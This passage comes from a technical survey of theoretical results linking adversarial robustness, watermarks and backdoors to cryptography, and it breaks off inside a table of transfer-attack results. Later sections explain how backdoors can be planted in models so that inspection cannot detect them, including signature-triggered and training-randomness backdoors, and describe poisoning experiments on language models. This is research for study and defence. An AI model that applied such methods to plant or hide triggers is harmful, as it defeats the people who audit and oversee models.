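Their proof draws the k circuits at random from the optimal strategy. Against any one opponent, the probability that this list does worse than the optimum by η or more is at most e^(−2kη²), which is less than 1/N for k this large. The expected number of opponents against which the list does that badly is therefore below 1, so at least one list comes within η of the optimum against all of them.

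### Where the square root comes from

There are at most (3s²)^s circuits of s gates, since each gate is one of three types and takes its inputs from one of at most s² pairs of places. The logarithm of this number is on the order of s log s, and so is the length k of the list.

A single circuit that plays the mixed strategy must contain all k circuits on the list and a selector that chooses one of them, so its size is on the order of s² log² s. To fit within S gates, s can be at most about √S / log S. The theorem's defence has size S because it contains such a list, but it only works against attackers small enough to be included in the game.

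The gap therefore comes from the proof method, which does not show that defending a task requires the square of the attacker's resources. The list also takes more computation as a circuit than it would on an ordinary computer, which could store the k circuits in memory and run only the chosen one. The storage would still grow roughly as the square, but the running time would not.

### How the value of the game decides the outcome

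The proof splits the possible values of the game at 19/24, or about 0.79.

If the value is at least 19/24, the task has a defence. The defender learns a classifier f and publishes it. When a batch arrives, the defender runs its strategy from the game to get a second set of answers. The defence raises an alarm if the strategy raises one, or if those answers differ from f's on more than 3εq inputs.

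Suppose this defence let through fewer than 13/24 of ordinary batches. An attacker in the game could then simply play an honest classifier and ordinary data. The defender would win at most all of the rounds with the attacker's batch and 13/24 of the others. Adding 1/48 for the chance that learning fails gives

½ + ½ · 13/24 + 1/48 = 19/24

The defender's real winning probability would be strictly below this, which contradicts the assumption about the value.

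Now suppose that, in more than 11/24 of games, some attacker could make f err on more than 7εq inputs without raising an alarm. In those games the second set of answers differs from f's on at most 3εq inputs, so it contains more than 4εq errors and the defender loses. The defender's overall winning probability would be at most about 0.78, again below the assumed value.

If the value is below 19/24, the attacker's strategy provides the basis for a watermark or an attack. The strategy's classifier f must be accurate with probability above 10/24. Otherwise, a defender could copy f's answers, raise an alarm on a coin flip and win more often than the value allows. If some circuit of size S can answer the attacker's batch with an error rate of at most 2ε in at least 21/24 of games, uniqueness holds and the task has a watermark. Otherwise, every circuit of size S exceeds that error rate in more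 than 3/24 of games, and in the proof this counts as a strong transferable attack.

The proof treats the strategies on the short lists as if they were optimal, which makes its constants slightly too favourable. A smaller η and slightly weaker constants would correct this.

### The squared-budget rule

Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the theorem. If an attacker has a computing budget of T, the defender can construct a defence with a budget of T², up to constant factors, whenever one exists under their assumptions.

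The hidden factors are large. The proof uses η = 1/32, so k must be more than 512 times the logarithm of the number of circuits. For attackers of 1,000 gates, the list needs about 7.6 million circuits of 1,000 gates each. This is about 7.6 billion gates in total, or about 7,600 times the square of the attacker's size.

The theorem is also weaker than the rule. It guarantees a defence of roughly this size if the task has neither a watermark nor an attack. If the task has one of those, a defence might still exist but need far more than T² gates. The proof shows that a suitable list of circuits exists, but to find it, a defender would have to solve a game with exponentially many moves. Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and searching for good strategies step by step, using algorithms developed for other large games, but they leave this to future work.

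They add that if a defence with a budget of T² fails, this is evidence that the task has a transferable attack. But another defence with the same budget might succeed, and even if none can, the task might have a watermark instead of an attack.

### Problems with the attack case

The attack in Theorem 5 breaks the definition's rule that s must be smaller than c, since it has c = 3/24 and s = 19/24.

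With these constants, an attacker can qualify without hiding anything. The noise images from the earlier example have labels that follow no pattern, so every defender gets about half of them wrong, but a simple test recognises them. Suppose the attacker sends a batch of noise in 39% of games and ordinary data in the rest. Every defender then makes too many errors in about 39% of games, well above the required 12.5%. No test can have an advantage above 0.39, because the other batches are ordinary, and this is just under the limit of 19/48 (about 0.396). Requiring s to be smaller than c rules out this attack, because an attacker that sends recognisable batches in a fraction p of games has a c of about p and an s of about 2p.

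Changing the constants would not solve the problem within the same proof. Let v be the value at which the proof splits its cases. The defence lets through at least 2v − 1 of ordinary batches and at most 2 − 2v of harmful ones, so it does better than chance only if v is above ¾. A watermark requires models trained from scratch to succeed more often than thieves, whose success rate is limited to v, so the uniqueness threshold must also be above ¾. An attack that exists because uniqueness fails therefore has a c below ¼, while its s is above ½ even with the correction below.

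The attack case therefore has no cryptographic content. With the theorem's learning probability of 47/48, the guaranteed distance falls from the earlier 0.06 to about 0.05, far below the 0.40 that small tests are allowed.

The circuit sizes are also a problem. The theorem states the attack for defenders of size S. The errors also hold for defenders of that size, because uniqueness fails for every circuit of size S. But undetectability comes from the game, in which circuits have at most about √S / log S gates. If S is 10¹⁸, the proof covers tests of about 17 million gates, and a larger test might recognise the attack. The attacker may have up to 10¹⁸ gates, but the theorem that turns attacks into EFID pairs needs tests at least as large as the attacker.

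Two other gaps in the proof can be repaired. The first is that the game rules out only tests that guess correctly with probability above 19/24. This corresponds to a difference of 14/24, or about 0.58, between the two alarm rates, but the definition allows a difference of at most 0.40.

The second gap is in the proof of unremovability. It assumes that a thief who answers the attacker's batches correctly would win the game, but half of the game's batches are ordinary, and the thief may answer those badly. For example, if f is wrong on every input the attacker sends, a thief can reverse all of f's answers. The thief then removes the watermark every time but wins only half of the rounds.

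The attacker can close both gaps by sending an ordinary batch half the time. The thief then has to do well on both kinds of batch, as in the game, and every test's advantage falls by half, to at most 0.29. Sending ordinary batches does not help with the order of c and s or with the size of the tests.

The theorem still shows that if a task has neither a defence nor a watermark, then some source of batches defeats every defender of size S at least one time in eight, and small tests cannot reliably recognise that source.

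### When the correct labels come from a simple class

A much better defence exists when the correct labelling always belongs to a known class of classifiers with a limited VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

Classifiers that label a number 1 if it lies in some interval and 0 otherwise have VC dimension 2. They can give two points any of the four possible labellings, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one.

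Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave an algorithm for such classes that tolerates any test inputs at all, including ones from an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the classifier and the training data. The algorithm, called Rejectron, may decline to answer some inputs. It receives n labelled training examples and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs, and works as follows:

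1. Find a classifier h in the class that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

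Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, or 100 if ε is 1%.

The algorithm needs only empirical risk minimisation, a procedure that finds the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on a given list of labelled examples. For step 2, the algorithm makes a list that contains each training example n + 1 times with h's label and each remaining test input once with the opposite of h's label. Misclassifying one training example then adds more errors than getting every test input right could remove, so the classifier with the fewest errors on this list is the one that step 2 needs.

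Few errors remain because the correct labelling is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining inputs, the correct labelling would disagree with h wherever h is wrong, and step 3 would not have stopped. This holds wherever the test inputs come from.

The algorithm is also unlikely to reject many ordinary inputs, because it never rejects any of the n training examples, and new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution.

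An example with intervals shows both effects. Suppose all 1,000 training examples are numbers between 0 and 100 with label 0, so h always answers 0. The true interval, if there is one, must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples. In an ordinary batch of 1,000 test inputs, a gap contains one input on average and almost never more than 20. If an attacker places 200 inputs in one gap, the algorithm finds an interval that contains them but no training example, and rejects them. With ε = 2%, it continues until no gap contains more than 20 inputs. Since the true interval lies within a single gap, h makes at most 20 errors on the remaining inputs.

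Głuch and colleagues turn this into a defence in their sense. Their defender publishes h, runs the algorithm on the attacker's batch and raises an alarm if it rejects more than ⅔ε of the inputs. On an ordinary batch, the algorithm almost always rejects at most ½ε of the inputs. If there is no alarm, h is wrong on at most the rejected inputs and another ½ε of the batch, so its total error is below 2ε. All the guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − ε, far better than the 13/24 and 11/24 of the main theorem. Because the total error is below 2ε, this defence also rules out strong transferable attacks, except those whose c is close to 0.

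### Why the batches must be large

Goldwasser and colleagues show that the error rate on the batch and the rejection rate on ordinary data are both at most about

√( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) )

where d is the VC dimension. The table gives the n that this formula requires. The algorithm needs that many labelled examples and a batch of the same size. The last row takes a VC dimension of one per weight for ResNet18, the network in Nakkiran's experiments, which is probably too low.

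| Class | VC dimension | n for a 5% limit | n for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 25,000 | 830,000 |
| A class of moderate size | 1,000 | 20 million | 600 million |
| A network with 11 million weights | 11 million | 350 billion | 10 trillion |

Ordinary learning needs far fewer samples. The half-circles in the encryption-based task also have a VC dimension of 2, and a learner needs only 50 samples to reach an average error of 1% there.

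Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, any method needs on the order of d/ε² labelled examples and d/ε² test inputs to keep errors and rejections down to ε. Głuch and colleagues use larger batches in their proof, with d · log² d / ε³ inputs.

Large batches are necessary because a defender can detect some attacks only by examining many inputs together. For example, an attacker who finds one ordinary-looking input that h gets wrong can send it thousands of times. A defender can notice the repetition in a large batch, but would have no reason to reject any single copy examined on its own.

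The earlier attack based on scarce data works with a batch of only 1,600 inputs. Its class has a VC dimension of 10¹², the number of positive points, and with ε = 1% the batch in Głuch and colleagues' proof would have about 1.6 × 10²¹ inputs. To cause errors on 2% of those, the attacker would have to use each positive point about 30 million times, while almost every point in an ordinary batch would appear once. The task therefore has a strong attack for small batches and a defence for very large ones.

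Głuch and colleagues build a watermark from the same set of points to show that watermarks and defences can coexist. The owner collects some positive points, trains f to label them 0, and sends either those points or an ordinary batch. They claim that a model trained from scratch would answer correctly 98% of the time. But such a model has almost certainly never seen most of the owner's positive points, and nearly all unseen points are negative, so it labels them 0 as well. It fails whenever the owner sends the positive points, which is half of the time, so the example is much closer to an attack than to a watermark. The error in the proof is that it treats the batch as a random set of points, although the owner chose them for their label.

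### Data is not the only obstacle

A small VC dimension limits how much data a defender needs, but not how much computation. The rejection algorithm is only as fast as its procedure for finding the best classifier in the class. Finding it is easy for intervals. In general, Głuch and colleagues assume that a polynomial-size circuit can do it, but they mention this assumption only at the end of the proof, not in the statement of the result.

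The assumption is essential. In the follow-up paper's task based on public-key encryption, the correct label is an encrypted bit, so the secret key determines the labelling. A key of m bits allows at most 2ᵐ labellings. Labelling a set of d points in every possible way takes 2ᵈ different classifiers, so the VC dimension is at most m, which may be a few thousand. Yet if the encryption is secure, this task has an attack that works against every polynomial-size defender.

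The rejection algorithm would defeat this attack if it could run. In step 2, it would have to find a key that decrypts all the training examples correctly and disagrees with h on the attacker's batch. The true key meets both conditions, but a small circuit that could find such keys would break the encryption.

The same applies to every task with a short description. If m bits determine the correct labelling, the VC dimension is at most m, and a defender with unlimited computing power needs only a polynomial number of samples. The only obstacle is computation, which fits the earlier argument that strong attacks on such tasks exist exactly when one-way functions do. So bounded VC dimension rules out strong attacks if the defender can also find the best classifier efficiently and receives large enough batches.

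### Large networks

We can conclude little about large neural networks from the rejection algorithm, partly because of the data requirements in the table and partly because such networks can memorise arbitrary labels, as Nakkiran's ResNet18 did with almost all of its wrongly labelled images. If the class contains a network for every labelling of the training examples and the test batch together, step 2 can always find one that agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on the whole batch, so the algorithm would reject everything, including ordinary data.

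Natural tasks may also violate the assumption that the correct labelling is in the class. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best classifier has an error rate of η on both the training and the test data, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. With η = 1%, that is about 10%, up to a constant factor.

Related methods can still be useful in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant on handwritten letters. The variant detects differences between the training and test inputs without using labels, so it can be used with any classifier. The training data contained only lower-case letters. In one test, an attacker repeated letters that the classifier got wrong, and in another, the test inputs included capitals. The simplest version had high accuracy and rejected mostly the attacker's letters or the capitals. These were small,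 controlled experiments, and the theoretical guarantee does not extend to large networks.

Głuch and colleagues acknowledge that standard learning bounds are ineffective for deep networks, which is partly why their definition of a learning task does not restrict the labelling to a class. Their main theorem therefore needs no bound on the VC dimension and could in principle apply to the tasks that large networks learn. But it does not show which of the three outcomes holds for those tasks, and the defence it offers is only slightly better than chance.

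## Other proofs that tie robustness to cryptography

Researchers were connecting adversarial examples with cryptography by 2018, six years before Głuch and colleagues published their theorems. Most of the other proofs concern small changes to ordinary inputs. They differ in what they assume, what they prove, and whether the attacker or the defender must commit first.

The claim that every defender loses to some attack is weaker than the claim that one attack beats every defender. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this difference can matter. In a simplified version of its task, an input consists of three encryptions of the same bit, each under a different secret key, and the correct label is that bit. The attacker may replace one of the three ciphertexts. The keys are so long that a small model can store only one.

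If the defender knows in advance which of the three ciphertexts the attacker can replace, a small model can always answer correctly by storing the key to one of the others. If the attacker chooses after seeing the model, it can replace the one ciphertext that the small model can read and make it answer wrongly, so no small model is robust to every choice. A large model can withstand every choice by storing all three keys and taking a majority vote. With n ciphertexts, a model that withstands every choice must be at least n/2 times as large as one built for a known choice.

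### A robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can find

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, start with the task of telling truly random n-bit strings from the outputs of a pseudorandom generator whose seed has n/2 bits. A robust classifier exists because the outputs are sparse. With n = 1,000, there are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and at most 2⁹⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings (about one in two billion) differ from some output in 100 bits or fewer. A classifier that answers "output" for every string within 50 bits of an output is therefore almost always right, even after an attacker flips 50 bits. But no efficient algorithm can compute this classifier, since such an algorithm would break the generator.

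The proof uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator to construct a task for which an efficient classifier exists but is hard to find. This generator has a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. The secret is two large primes p and q, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and all arithmetic is modulo N = pq. The generator starts from a square, repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one.

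For example, let p = 7 and q = 11, so N = 77. If the sequence starts at 4, the next value is 9, because 9² = 81, which is 4 modulo 77. Then come 25 and 16, so the output bits are 1, 1, 0. Someone who knows the factors can find each root by working modulo 7 and modulo 11 separately and combining the results. For large primes, nobody has published an efficient method that needs only N.

Each string from the generator contains the starting value followed by the output bits. A classifier that knows p and q, the factors of N, can recompute the bits and check them. The string looks random to every efficient algorithm that lacks the factors, under the quadratic residuosity assumption that squares modulo N are hard to tell from certain non-squares. A learner with unlimited computing power needs only about as many samples as the secret has bits. The learner is therefore held back by limited computing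 power, whereas in the attack on the circle it was held back by limited data.

This task is hard even without an attacker, but Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one coordinate containing the correct label, which an ordinary learner can copy. An attacker can erase this coordinate with a small change. Every efficient learner then does little better than guessing on the altered inputs for at least some choice of p and q. The visible bit in the attack that Gluch and colleagues built from public-key encryption plays the same role.

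An earlier paper by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved a similar result for statistical-query algorithms, which don't see individual samples but can query the average of a function over the data, with a small error. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier for the task in that paper. The result doesn't cover some efficient algorithms, such as solving a system of equations exactly. The robust classifier also tolerated much smaller changes, of length slightly below √(log n), where n is the number of coordinates and a typical input has length around √n. For a million coordinates, the changes have length less than 4 and the input has length around 1,000, ignoring constants.

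### Larger changes and weaker assumptions

Degwekar and colleagues noticed a gap in the trapdoor construction. The check with p and q fails if the attacker flips even a few bits of the starting value, although Bubeck and colleagues state that the robust classifier is efficient and withstands large changes. A classifier could try every way of undoing the flips, but for a string of 10,000 bits, there are about 170 billion ways to flip three bits and about 10⁸⁷ ways to flip thirty. Whether a faster method exists is an open problem in computational number theory.

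Their repair uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits change. It also uses a pseudorandom function F with a secret key k and one output bit. The task works as follows:

1. Draw a random string x. For class 0, append the bit F(x). For class 1, append the opposite bit.
2. Encode the result as an m-bit codeword.
3. Write the class number in front.

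The first bit makes ordinary inputs easy to classify, but the attacker sets it to 0. A classifier that has the key k can ignore the first bit, correct up to m/8 flipped bits in the codeword and compare the appended bit with F(x). A learner without k would have to predict F on a string it has almost certainly never seen, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. This construction needs only one-way functions.

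They also give a version that needs no assumption. It replaces F with a fixed function that no small circuit can compute noticeably better than by guessing, and a counting argument shows that such functions exist. A robust classifier still exists, but none is efficient. Like the earlier task with randomly reversed labels, this one is hard because its labels have no short description, and it involves no cryptography.

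*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows that robust learning is hard if some class of functions is hard to learn even without the robustness requirement. Here "hard" means that each efficient learner fails on some function and some distribution of inputs, which may differ from learner to learner. Researchers believe that this assumption is too weak to imply that one-way functions exist. If they are right, the hardness of robust learning in this sense is not enough to build cryptography.

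Robust learning can also fail with unlimited computation. In an example from the same paper, the correct label is always the first bit of the input or always the second. These two bits are equal in all the data, so a learner can't tell which rule is right from any number of samples. After an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, so every classifier is wrong under one of them.

### From hard robust learning to one-way functions

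The converse result is Theorem 9.1 of Degwekar and colleagues. It has two conditions:

- Some classifier R gives the right answer for at least 90% of the inputs in each class, whatever permitted change an attacker makes.
- There is one efficient attacker P such that every efficiently learned classifier is right on at most 60% of the inputs that P has altered.

The theorem's conclusion is that one-way functions exist. The proof compares the distribution of class 0 inputs with that of class 1 inputs, after P has altered both.

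The distributions of altered class-0 and class-1 inputs are far apart. R returns 1 on at least 90% of the altered class-1 inputs and at most 10% of the altered class-0 inputs, so the statistical distance is at least 0.8. The distributions are also hard to distinguish efficiently. A test with advantage a, used as a classifier, is right with probability ½ + a/2. No efficiently learned classifier exceeds 60% accuracy, so no efficient test has an advantage above 0.2.

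Goldreich's construction would need the limit on efficient tests to be negligible. Degwekar and colleagues rely on a known result that allows constants, provided the square of the distance exceeds that limit. Here the distance is 0.8, and its square, 0.64, exceeds the limit of 0.2. By the same result, the earlier sketch that derived one-way functions from strong transferable attacks should also work with a constant s, such as 0.02, as long as the limit holds for every polynomial-size test.

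The proof requires that an efficient algorithm can sample both the task and its inputs, but the printed theorem omits this condition. Without it, the theorem would imply that one-way functions exist unconditionally, because the version of the paper's task that needs no assumption meets both printed conditions.

The distance holds for a fixed task, but the indistinguishability holds only on average over random tasks, as in Theorem 8 of Głuch and colleagues. In the task with the pseudorandom function, averaging over all keys makes the altered inputs of both classes almost identical. The earlier remedy of attaching a long list of labelled samples to each string should work here too.

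Under slightly stronger conditions, the same idea gives a form of public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender draws an input from the class that matches the bit and lets P alter it. Whoever holds the robust classifier decrypts the bit by classifying the altered input. This requires that anyone can produce new inputs of both classes, and that whoever sets up the task also obtains the robust classifier.

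Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if natural tasks such as image classification produced cryptography. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that when a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can find it, but researchers have not yet discovered that algorithm. This is a judgement about plausibility, and the theorem leaves open the possibility that no such algorithm exists.

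### One attacker for all, or one for each time limit

Theorem 9.1 requires a single attacker that beats every efficient learner. Most real attacks are weaker than this, because they examine a particular classifier and search for inputs that it gets wrong. There are three versions of the requirement, where L stands for an efficient learner and P for an efficient attacker:

- **One attacker for all learners:** there is a P that beats every L.
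- **One attacker for each time limit:** for every T there is an attacker P_T that beats every L with running time up to T.
- **One attacker for each learner:** for every L there is a P that beats it.

Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether the third version implies one-way functions. When the attacker may query the classifier, a min-max argument like the one Głuch and colleagues use turns the third version into the second, but Degwekar and colleagues point out that the second is still not enough to imply one-way functions.

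The reason is that the attacker P_T may take time equal to any fixed power of T, such as T². The proof uses the attacker to draw samples, so the sampler would also take time T², while the theorem covers only tests that take time T. A test that ran as long as the sampler might tell the distributions apart. Raising T does not help, because the sampler slows down as well. For example, with inputs of n = 1,000 bits and T = n³, the tests may take a billion steps and the sampler a billion billion. A one-way function must be computable in one fixed polynomial time and still resist every polynomial-time attempt to invert it.

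The attack in the main theorem of Głuch and colleagues has the same limit, because the attacker may be much larger than the tests it provably evades. Even with better constants, the attack would not give one-way functions.

### Hardness that protects the defender

An adversarial example may exist even though no efficient attacker can find it. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) use digital signatures to build a task with this property. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message.

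The construction starts with any task and any classifier that has adversarial examples. For each input x, the new task generates a fresh key pair and attaches the public key and a signature of x. The new classifier checks the signature, reports tampering if it is invalid, and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer.

An attacker that changes x needs a new signature and cannot compute one efficiently. It could substitute a public key whose secret key it knows, but the task stores the public key in an error-correcting code, so this would take more changes than the rules permit. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find an adversarial example for the old classifier and forge the example's signature by trying every possibility. The signature is short, so the total change stays small. Such short signatures require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, which is a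 stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

If the old classifier misclassifies a fraction α of ordinary inputs and adversarial examples exist for a larger fraction β, efficient attackers succeed on about α of the inputs and attackers with unlimited computation succeed on about β. Another construction does not use the tampering report. Against it, efficient attackers almost never succeed, while unlimited ones make the classifier wrong about half the time.

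Not every task can benefit from this. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier proof by two of them, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, for inputs whose coordinates are independent. When attackers are limited in how many coordinates they can change, efficient attackers can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of them.

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If an efficient algorithm can draw the inputs, and attackers with unlimited computing power succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then an efficient algorithm can produce logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm can find one. A natural formula would state that some permitted change to a given input fools the classifier, and its solution would be that change.

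The converse leaves open whether one-way functions follow. One-way functions would let someone generate a hard problem together with its solution, but here the algorithm produces only the problem. In the signature task it could produce both because it has the signing key, but in general nobody may be able to sample an input together with its adversarial example.

The table compares the results so far.

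| Result | Assumption | Conclusion | Who must beat whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | Quadratic residuosity | Ordinary learning is easy, robust learning is hard | For every efficient learner, there is a task on which it fails |
| Degwekar and colleagues, construction | One-way functions | The same, with an efficient classifier that tolerates large changes | One attacker beats every efficient learner |
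| Degwekar and colleagues, Theorem 9.1 | Hard robust learning on tasks that are efficient to draw | One-way functions | One attacker must beat every efficient learner |
| Gourdeau and colleagues | A class that is hard to learn | Robust learning is hard | For every efficient learner, there is a task on which it fails |
| Garg and colleagues, construction | One-way functions with exponential hardness | Adversarial examples exist but are hard to find | One classifier withstands every efficient attacker |
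| Garg and colleagues, converse | Unlimited attackers do better than efficient ones | Formulas whose solutions are hard to find | One classifier withstands every efficient attacker better than unlimited ones |

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. The attacker is whoever trains or alters the model, whereas in the attacks so far the defender controls its own model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide a backdoor with digital signatures, which the construction by Garg and colleagues used to protect the defender. In outline, the altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest and changes its answer if so. Someone who can only query the model has no efficient way to find an input on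 which its answer differs from the original model's.

A defence that can only query the model is a limited test, since anyone who reads the model's code might see the check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also give a backdoor for models that learn from randomly chosen features. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with its random choices. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with all the weights and the training data. The attacker can add the trigger to any input with a small change, so the backdoored model has an adversarial example near every input even if the honest model has none. Therefore, no efficient inspection of such a model can certify that it is robust.

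These results concern inspection of a model on its own. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. Their game fixes the order of the choices:

1. The defender fixes a detection method, which the attacker knows.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
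3. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger x*.
4. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
5. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, it could take a function with a backdoor at x* and remove the backdoor to obtain f*. The two cases could then look exactly alike, and no detection method would do better than guessing.

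With unlimited computing power, defence succeeds with probability close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The defender uses labelled samples of the function it received to predict the original function's answer at the given input. It repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the received function's answer.

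For example, let d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁹, and let each prediction use about 100 million samples. Even with labels from f, the chance of a wrong prediction is at most d/10⁸, or one in 100,000. The chance that the samples include a point where f and f* differ is at most 10%. Repeating the procedure makes it very unlikely that such points determine the outcome of the vote.

Limits on computation change the result, as they did for the rejection algorithm. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The converse is false, so defence can be easier than learning. For example, when inputs are uniformly random, a defence for decision trees of polynomial size takes only as long as evaluating one tree.

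Christiano and colleagues prove that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The main assumption is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way of rewriting circuits so that, given two circuits with the same size and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell which one was rewritten. Combined with a special kind of pseudorandom function, it lets the attacker change the answer at x* and hide the change.

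A defender may be able to remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for functions that are close to linear or to polynomials. A linear function satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. With suitable arithmetic and a random r, x + r and r are each uniformly random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. If the altered model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time, even at the trigger. The method requires the correct answers to follow a simple rule, and no such rule is known for image labels.

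The attacker's access also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. Such an attacker can plant a backdoor only if ordinary training learns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can also learn that rule by running the same training. A rule that no efficient algorithm can learn therefore cannot enter the model through labels.

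Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the secret required solving a problem similar to Learning with Errors, both stayed at chance. The proof assumes the defender has representative examples of triggers, which may be hard to obtain in practice. It also does not cover the backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, which are inserted through the randomness or the weights.

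### Correcting answers and detecting attacks

A defender can withstand an attack by answering correctly or by detecting the attack. Gluch and colleagues study how these two abilities relate in classification and in generation, where one question can have many valid answers. Other researchers have proved related limits on filters that screen the inputs of language models.

For classification, they show that the three-way theorem of Głuch and colleagues does not need its watermark case. If a circuit of about √S / (4 log S) gates can learn a task, the task has either a strong transferable attack or a defence, in the follow-up paper's sense of average error and alarm rates. The attack or defence has size on the order of S and works against opponents much smaller than √S. As before, the result gives one attacker for each size limit, so it does not imply that one-way functions exist.

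The proof uses a game in which the defender's score is its chance of answering correctly plus its advantage in detecting the attack. If the attacker can keep this score low, it has a transferable attack. Otherwise the defender publishes an ordinary classifier f and uses its strategy from the game to check inputs. A secret coin flip decides whether the defender flags the inputs that the strategy flags or those on which the strategy's answer differs from f's. The second check works because two different answers to a classification question cannot both be right.

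The guarantees remain weak. For one choice of constants, the attack causes an average error rate of at least 21% and changes the alarm rate by at most 2 percentage points. The alternative is a defence that either keeps f's error rate at or below 54% or changes the alarm rate by at least 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a 0.1-point change could take about a million inputs. In the same terms, the original theorem limits the attack's change in the alarm rate to 58 percentage points and f's error rate under the defence to 92%.

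Some generation tasks have neither an attack nor a defence of this kind. In one constructed example, each input contains the state of a long computation after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps later, with its own proof. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides ℓ.

Suppose the defender must publish a fixed model f after a training run of S = 10¹² steps. The attacker gives f a question, then uses each answer as the next question. After t rounds, ℓ is about t²/4, so f can no longer answer after about two million rounds. The attacker encrypts the question reached at that point and sends it, so the defender cannot see that ℓ is unusually large.

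A defender that can compute after it receives the question does much better. It continues the computation for about √S (a million) steps, working on encrypted data if necessary. This defender withstands every attacker with up to about S gates, so the task has no strong transferable attack at that size. The task also has no defence with a fixed model, even against attackers with somewhat fewer than S gates.

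The same separation cannot occur in classification, because a defender that could reliably correct f's answers after receiving a question could also detect attacks by flagging inputs on which the corrected answer differs from f's. In generation, both answers may be valid, so a difference does not imply an error.

The example rests on much stronger assumptions than one-way functions. It needs identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, in which any string can act as a public key, computations that parallel hardware cannot speed up much, and short proofs that a party can extend one step at a time. Another version, in which the defender needs fresh samples instead of extra time, replaces the computation steps with digital signatures and adds short proofs that reveal only the number of signatures.

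Gluch and colleagues present the result as formal evidence that more computation at answer time can make a model more robust, an effect also seen in some experiments with reasoning models. However, their defender runs a separate computation that does not use the trained model, so it is only loosely comparable to a model that reasons for longer. They leave open whether a classification task can lack both an attack and a defence when the gap in resources is smaller than quadratic, and whether every learnable generative task has one or the other when the gap is large enough.

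## How far attacks transfer between current systems

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured transfer between dozens of image classifiers, between several kinds of defence, and between models that take both images and text. They tested ordinary transfer, from chosen surrogates to chosen targets. An experiment cannot test every defender up to a given circuit size, but it can show whether a single attack gets past every target in the test, including those built to resist attacks. The results depend heavily on how much the attacker may change an image and on what counts as a success.

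Each budget below is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. Most tests allow a change of 16, and some allow only 4.

### Adversarially trained models as surrogates

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack directly. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) asked whether it also makes the model a better surrogate. They adversarially trained 36 image classifiers of different designs with a budget of 2, and used standard versions of the same designs for comparison. The 72 models would have made 5,184 surrogate-target pairs, so they measured transfer from only eight surrogates to sixteen targets. The surrogates were standard and adversarially trained versions of four small models (three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches). The targets were standard and adversarially trained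 versions of eight larger models.

The attacks had a budget of 16 and were tested on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each row of the table is an average over 32 surrogate-target pairs. The accuracies on unaltered images and the shares in the last column are derived from the paper's full results.

| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers lost |
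|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
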